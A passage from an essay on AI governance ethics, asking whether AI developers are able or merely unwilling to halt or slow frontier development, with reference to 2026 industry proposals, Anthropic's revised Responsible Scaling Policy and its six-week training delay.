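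In every row of the table, each developer can stop, and one developer stopping doesn't prevent the others from stopping. Communication and inspection change whether each can stop as its part of a joint effort, with good reason to expect the others to do theirs. Schwenkenbecher says that people can increase their joint ability, or create it, by sharing information about what needs doing and who is willing to help. So the developers may have little joint ability at the start and much more after they have talked and let inspectors in.

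Collins points out that an agent that can't do something now may still be able to take steps now that would let it do so later. She credits Pinkert with analyzing such abilities in groups that have no decision procedure. If the three developers can't halt together this week but could negotiate, hire inspectors and halt by June, they can have a joint duty to halt by June. That duty would require them to start negotiating now.

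### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies publicly asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing the whole field. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that nobody has these tools and that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. It had 1,134 signatories on July 28 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

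John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. The three developers in the first row of the table lack that common knowledge. But the signatories signed as employees, so a rival can learn from their signatures what many of its competitors' staff want, while no company is committed to slowing down.

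*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for a slowdown in three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees to check whether it kept its commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably, and *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the backers.

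By the end of the month, President Trump and six AI companies had signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. But *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." So the companies showed that they could all sign an accord within weeks, but this one was not an agreement to slow down.

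In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. It would also limit how fast companies may use AI systems to build their successors, making them wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI wants to slow the pace too.

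Amodei stressed in September that his plan did not mean stopping training models, and in November he called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. The last two are reasons not to want a halt. The first is a good reason to fear a halt that only democracies observe, but it doesn't show that a halt that includes China is impossible. He also wrote that if Anthropic came to think AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". So he seems to think that his own company can stop, but that getting everyone to stop is infeasible.

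A slowdown would also not by itself meet an assurance requirement like Russell's, since a 90-day wait meets the requirement only if someone produces the evidence in that time. But a slowdown would help with a later halt, because both need inspectors and an authority that can enforce the rules.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that the companies would shape the rules to benefit themselves. Karpf, who favors regulation, has a related worry because Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. In a post on X archived by The Code, someone writing for Anthropic replied that the company wants to slow only the very best models and leave those catching up unconstrained. Rules like that would shrink the leaders' lead. They would also have to cover any company that caught up, or the slowdown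 would only change who was ahead.

Sacks's objection is about who would benefit from the plan, and an unfair plan can still be feasible. But his objection does affect feasibility, because the plan depends on government help and he advises the president. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Antitrust law, for example, restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products.

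Enforcement is another obstacle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework under which companies would have to pass an assessment before releasing a system. This would depend on CAISI, the US government's AI testing agency, having enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. But because there are only about five leading companies, the institute thinks a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than one run by private assessors. Liability for severe harm would attach consequences to breaching the other duties, but the institute finds that nobody has yet turned this principle into a workable standard.

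Verification across borders looks much harder. Evaluators embedded at Anthropic can see what the company is doing, but China is unlikely to let American evaluators into a secret government laboratory, and the United States is unlikely to let Chinese evaluators into one of its own. Amodei mentions the challenge of verifying that authoritarian governments comply. The American companies therefore seem to have a fair amount of joint ability to slow down if their government helps, and they could have more within months. There is much less evidence that the United States and China could verify a joint halt, so the claim that they can already carry one out is speculative.

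### Does unwillingness count as inability?

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If that is true, a joint halt is unlikely. But Gao wrote "willing", not "able", and Collins argues that an agent doesn't lose a duty just because it is unlikely to fulfill it. If the mafia could dissolve itself through its own procedures, the fact that it never will would be a poor excuse for not doing so.

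The case is less clear when each member of a group points to the others. If none of the passers-by at the accident feels like helping, and they all know it, each can truthfully say "I can't lift the car, because the others won't help." That may excuse each of them from pushing at the car alone, though Schwenkenbecher thinks that in an emergency a conscientious person would first try to win the others over. But together they can't excuse themselves by saying "We couldn't lift it, because we didn't want to." In a similar case, Blomberg and Petersson judge that Agnetha and Benny still violate their duty to save the children if both know that neither will help.

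Fear can be a better excuse than lack of will. Lawford-Smith asks whether the German military was able to overthrow Hitler. It had the weapons and training, but a soldier who began to plan a coup would probably have confided in an informant and been executed. She concludes that the soldiers were effectively unable to do their parts, so the military was unable to carry out a coup. Her view is more lenient than Vranas's, on which you can be able to do something that would kill you, but it doesn't help the AI companies much. An executive who proposes a joint halt may annoy investors and perhaps lose a job, but more than a thousand people in the industry, including several of its leaders, signed a call for coordination.

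Suppose an expert puts the chance of a joint halt next year at 5 percent. If the chance is low because no inspector could tell whether a rival had stopped, the developers have little joint ability to halt, and for now they should work on better inspection. If it is low because each chief executive would rather win, the 5 percent is a prediction that they will fail in their duty, and it does not excuse them. In practice the figure would reflect both reasons. The developers could find out how much of the low figure is due to mistrust by offering to let each other's inspectors in.

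## Does being in a race make a developer unable to stop?

A company that would stop if its rivals stopped must still decide what to do while they continue. Some executives say they have no choice, but they usually say so in interviews or in private, where it is hard to tell whether they mean they can't stop or don't want to. Anthropic has explained its reasoning in far more detail. It once promised in writing to pause if its safeguards fell behind, but replaced that promise with narrower ones in February 2026.

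### The promise to pause

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company first published in September 2023 as a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The rules had an if-then form. If a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what models at those levels would be able to do.

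According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before 3.0, Anthropic still called the policy a "public commitment" not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic had allowed itself to proceed only with safeguards in place, so it could comply by pausing, however hard the safeguards turned out to be.

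The promise got its main test in May 2025, when Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic later judged the cost reasonable. But in the same month it narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and now it excluded all sophisticated insiders. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the reason was that few employees could steal a model, so they make little difference to the risk. Outsiders can't easily check whether this low risk mattered more to the company than the difficulty of defending against such insiders.

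### Why Anthropic changed the policy

When it released version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that parts of its plan had not worked. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would be a clear signal to governments and other companies, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available.

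Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The safeguards for the most capable models might prove "outright impossible" without collective action. Anthropic gave the example of RAND's finding that no company can yet protect its models against the most capable states. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

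In version 3.0, Anthropic added the argument that the danger to the world depends on all developers, whereas its old policy required it to make its own models acceptably safe whatever other companies did. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace of AI development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

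### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is greatest for AI that could automate the work of large teams of top researchers, including AI research itself:

| What the industry should do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|
| Argue strongly that nobody, not even a team backed by a leading state, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe | Fund ambitious research projects on security |
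| Argue strongly that malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, could not do so either | Record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behavior |
| Argue strongly that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself | Test the model's behavior systematically and publish the findings |

The left column sets an assurance requirement, and the right column lists tasks. Anthropic could complete every task without being able to make any of the arguments on the left, and nothing in the table would then require it to stop. For some less capable models, such as those that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for the industry. For models that could automate research, it expects only to lead the industry in reducing risk.

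Anthropic cited RAND's highest security level, SL5, as impossible, but it recommends only roughly SL4, even for AI that can automate research. One reason is that developers who all follow the same credible safety rules wouldn't need to protect their models from each other. SL4 may also be too much for one company on a tight schedule, but RAND's finding about SL5 doesn't show that.

Anthropic now also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals meant to be ambitious but achievable. The company says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't achieve it. This sensible rule is close to the opposite of the argument for lapse. It is also in tension with the document that contains it, which drops an older promise partly because the company doubted that it could build the safeguards. But Anthropic may seldom have to apply the rule, since it chooses goals it thinks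 it can achieve.

One of Anthropic's goals was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The method had to work at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company set this goal in February 2026 with a deadline of January 1, 2027, and completed it in October. So publishing goals can get difficult work done early, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had met this one. Other goals were easier. Anthropic (2026) noted in its log of changes that in April it completed the goal of launching its security research projects, which required much less than securing its models.

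Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the danger. Anthropic may conclude that AI is creating a high risk across the industry but that it should go ahead anyway, partly because its own models add little to a danger that others create. In that case, it must also use the report to compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its public mission, must approve the report. Anthropic therefore has a formal procedure for using the argument that someone else will build it anyway. Making this argument publicly is better than making it privately, but doing so does not reduce the risk.

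### When Anthropic would still have to wait

Appendix A of version 3.0 contains three commitments that depend on other companies. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
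| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until it is at least as safe as they are |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a clearly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race with one careless competitor, which is the situation people worry about most. Suppose two equally advanced companies, X and Y, both adopt Appendix A, and neither can argue convincingly that its models are safe. Neither has to wait, because neither is clearly ahead and each has a competitor that isn't safe. Both can keep building and still comply. To wait together, they would need a further agreement, just as the three developers who had conditionally promised to stop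 needed a starting date.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and version 3.4 was still listed as current on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026). In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the company would "strongly consider" doing so even in situations the table doesn't cover. These statements make clear that Anthropic thinks it can pause, though they don't commit it to doing so.

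The April and July revisions also changed the threshold for automated AI research, on which the first two commitments depend. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. The threshold doesn't count as crossed if progress is steady overall but would be much slower without AI's help. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it admits has been hard to define. Even if the definition is sound, Anthropic has less reason to fear its commitments because it decides when they apply.

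### Was it unable to pause, or unwilling?

In its case for version 3.0, Anthropic claims that it might be unable to build the strongest safeguards by itself and that pausing unilaterally could make the world less safe. Only the first claim is about ability.

The old policy let Anthropic comply either by having the safeguards ready or by pausing until they were. Even if the safeguards were unachievable, it could still pause. Anthropic argued that pausing alone might have bad consequences, not that it was unable to pause. It even commits to delays in Appendix A, which would make no sense if it thought delay was impossible.

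Anthropic's case for dropping its promise depends mostly on the argument about competitors and very little on "ought implies can". If every serious competitor had credibly agreed to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind, Anthropic would have had little reason to drop its own promise, however difficult the safeguards were. And even if Anthropic could certainly build the safeguards, but only by pausing for two years, it would still worry about what its competitors would do in that time.

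That argument could still be right. A lone pause might only please the companies close behind. It might also fail as a warning, because if the evidence of danger is ambiguous, governments may conclude that Anthropic is raising a false alarm. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives rough numbers. If AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly, and 60 percent when a competitor does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.

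This assumes that stopping alone would have no effect on whether anyone else stops. Suppose it had a probability s of leading to a general halt, and that a general halt would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 percent. Stopping would then be better if

0.95s + 0.6(1 − s) > 0.8

which means that s has to be above about 57 percent. Few people would put it that high for a sudden and permanent stop, so on these figures the reader has a point. But the figures leave out shorter delays, which cost less. They also accept a one-in-five chance of disaster on behalf of people whom nobody has asked.

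Some evidence suggests that competitors follow Anthropic's example. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of its own. Publishing a policy is much easier than pausing, so this doesn't show that they would also pause if Anthropic did. But if competitors copy Anthropic's promises, they may also drop those promises when Anthropic does, which is a drawback of the 2026 revision.

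### Was Anthropic free to change its mind?

Critics of the revision argue that a promise to pause is worth having only if it still holds when pausing would hurt the company. If a company can rewrite the promise whenever its leaders think a pause would be unwise, we learn only that it will pause when it wants to. People who joined Anthropic or defended it because of the promise could also complain that it has let them down, just as Brown could complain when Adams went to the movies.

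Anthropic's defenders reply that the policy always allowed for revision. The company called it a "living document", and earlier versions warned that it might relax its requirements if competitors ignored similar ones. This is a fair reply to anyone who thought the details would never change. It is a weaker defense of removing the general promise to pause, which was the part that made the policy demanding, because a right to revise the details doesn't include a right to drop the main commitment.

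A related reply appeals to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023. METR suggested that companies could include an escape clause, which would let a company continue despite missing safeguards if its competitors' work created unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its work was no longer safe.

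So the original idea did allow a company to keep going in a bad enough race. But a company could use the clause only once the emergency had arrived, and by its own account Anthropic rewrote its policy before then. A company using the clause would also have had to announce that it was continuing even though doing so wasn't safe. Version 3.0 keeps part of this requirement, since Anthropic says it will acknowledge when its models pose significant risks. But a passage in a long report published every few months is less likely to alarm a government than such an announcement.

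The best defense of the revision is that the old promise was distorting safety work. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold may force the company to stop, its staff will feel great pressure to find that it hasn't. They may also spend their time meeting the letter of a requirement when other work would do more good. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic concluded that its latest model had not crossed one of the thresholds for automated research. It admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Pressure to avoid a stop could affect a judgment like that, though this example doesn't show that it did.

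But if a company can't judge itself impartially when the result might be a pause, another possible conclusion is that somebody else should judge it. Version 3.0 recommends that, across the industry, third parties decide which companies must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Anthropic could have asked outsiders to decide when its own promise applied. That might have been slow and awkward, and outsiders make mistakes too, but it would have dealt with the distortion in Anthropic's judgment without giving up the promise to pause.

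The criticism grew in the fall of 2026. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, days before Anthropic's shares began trading in November, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. According to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026), the organizers cited the February revision, and the statement's signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

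The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has a similar complaint about what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and other companies copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's practices are badly inadequate, so he doubts that better practices are worth a faster race. He adds that, by Amodei's account, a company can set an example from second place. If so, Anthropic could fall back a little and keep its influence, which weakens the argument that a careful developer must stay at the front.

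GovAI gives the policies more credit, noting that they served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. By Anthropic's account, these laws require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. That requirement is closer to the reports and plans of version 3.0 than to the older promise to pause. This fits one defense of the revision, that governments are most ready to require what companies already do. But a government looking for a company example of a binding pause would now have a harder time finding one.

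### Six weeks

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security than the company had at the time. No incident had prompted the decision, and no competitor had agreed to wait. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its classifiers, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

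Lotz quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. So a leading developer can slow down by itself, without an agreement or an emergency, but it loses significant ground to competitors. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models, although Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days.

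It is harder to say how much the delay itself achieves. Another reader under StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would use the time and computing power on later stages of their training. If so, Anthropic would be giving up much less than it seems to be. But Nolan reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees, including several senior leaders, from teams that build its models to safety and security work. It would have little need to do that just to fill a gap in its schedule. Anthropic also says it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, and a longer delay would be better evidence than the announcement.

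The delay also matters for Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop for good if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. An assurance requirement makes a developer wait until it can show that a system is safe, whereas under Amodei's rule it continues until it believes that safety is impossible. Anthropic's biological tests could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high, so the company would wait under the first rule and continue under the second. The race makes this uncertainty harder to resolve, because companies release new models before the studies of the old ones are finished. But companies choose their own release dates, and one that waited for its studies would be uncertain less often.

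### Executives who say they are trapped

Russell's claim that some heads of AI companies wish they could stop is hard to check. It also fits poorly with the public position of one of them, Amodei, who calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. Perhaps he would welcome a pause that included China and opposes only one that didn't. But someone who thinks stopping would be a mistake isn't being forced to continue.

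The reasons that executives give, or that others give for them, are of different kinds:

| Reason for not stopping | What kind of reason it is | Who created it | Was it foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest safeguards won't be ready in time | Inability to meet the standard on schedule, but not to stop | Partly the company, which sets the schedule | Yes |
| Rivals will carry on | Cost, and perhaps futility | All the companies in the race | Yes, for anyone who joined it |
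| The board would replace the chief executive | Cost to the executive, unwillingness of the company | The company's directors and owners | Usually |
| The company has committed too much money | Cost | The company and its lenders and suppliers | Yes |
| Investors would sell their shares | Cost, if the prediction is right | The company, by raising money on hopes of growth | Yes |

Anthropic writes that when it made its old policy in 2023, it recognized that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by then. That hope was reasonable, and the policy also included a plan to pause if no help came. Since the company promised to pause knowing that it might have no other way to comply, the difficulty of the safeguards is a poor reason for dropping that promise.

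A chief executive and the company are different agents, so the executive may be unable to make the company stop even though the company is able to. An executive who orders a halt may be replaced within a week by a successor who cancels the order. The company could still have stopped if its directors had been willing to support the order. The executive also still has a duty to do what one person can, which includes refusing to sign off on a dangerous release, telling the public why, and resigning. This would be a large sacrifice, but people in far less comfortable positions sometimes make it.

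Some executives also help to create the opinion that constrains them. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz's response to an essay that Amodei published in January 2026, accuses Amodei of narrowing the range of actions that people will consider. When the head of a leading AI company says that a pause is infeasible, politicians have less reason to prepare for one, and it becomes somewhat less feasible. He may sincerely believe it, and he may be right. But because his prediction helps to make itself true, it can't excuse him as fully as a prediction about something he can't influence, such as the weather.

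### Money already promised

A race commitment is a plan, investment or promise that leaves a developer worse off if it slows down while its rivals continue. The largest examples are in construction. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of future spending at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The count includes data centers, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the five but rent much of their computing power from companies that are.

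These contracts require the companies to pay, but they don't require them to train more powerful models. A company that stopped training such models could still run its existing ones, use the machines for other computing, or rent them out. It would probably earn less, and it might lose a lot of money.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer earns $4 billion a year from its existing models and is considering leasing a data center for $10 billion a year. The center would bring in $16 billion a year if used to train and sell a more powerful system, and $7 billion if used for anything else.

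| | Yearly profit if it builds the new system | Yearly profit if it refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Before it signs the lease | 4 + 16 − 10 = $10 billion | $4 billion |
| After it signs the lease | 4 + 16 − 10 = $10 billion | 4 + 7 − 10 = $1 billion |

By refraining, the developer would give up 6 billion dollars a year before signing the lease and 9 billion after. If its existing models earned only 2 billion, refraining after signing would lose it a billion a year and might eventually bankrupt it, whereas without the lease it would have been comfortably profitable. It can refrain in all these cases, and the lease only makes refraining more expensive.

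The extra 3 billion is a real loss, and it may hurt employees and lenders who had no say in the decision. But the developer took on the risk of that loss knowing that it might have to stop. If the loss counted in full as a reason for building, a developer could weaken its own duty to refrain just by signing larger contracts, as Margo avoided paying for her coffee by leaving her wallet at home. It seems fairer to give the loss little weight on the developer's own behalf, and to treat harm to employees and others as a reason for compensating them.

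Investors may be less of an obstacle than executives fear. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that Anthropic's stock market debut on November 19 raised a record 81 billion dollars. Eleven days later the company announced the delay, and Nolan reports that its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning's trading. Rumors of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had also circulated over the weekend, and investors may have concluded that the next model would be very powerful. They might react differently to a delay of two years. Still, the rise in share price counts against the idea that shareholders will punish any delay.

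A developer can also make stopping cheaper before the need arises. It can ask for a clause in its leases that lets it leave for a fee if it has to halt, keep enough cash to survive a year without a new model, and warn investors that it may hold back a finished system. These steps cost money, and a rival that skips them may grow faster. But if the developer signs a 30-year lease without such a clause and later says it can't afford to stop, it is much like Adams at half past five, who can no longer reach Brown because he chose to go to the movies.
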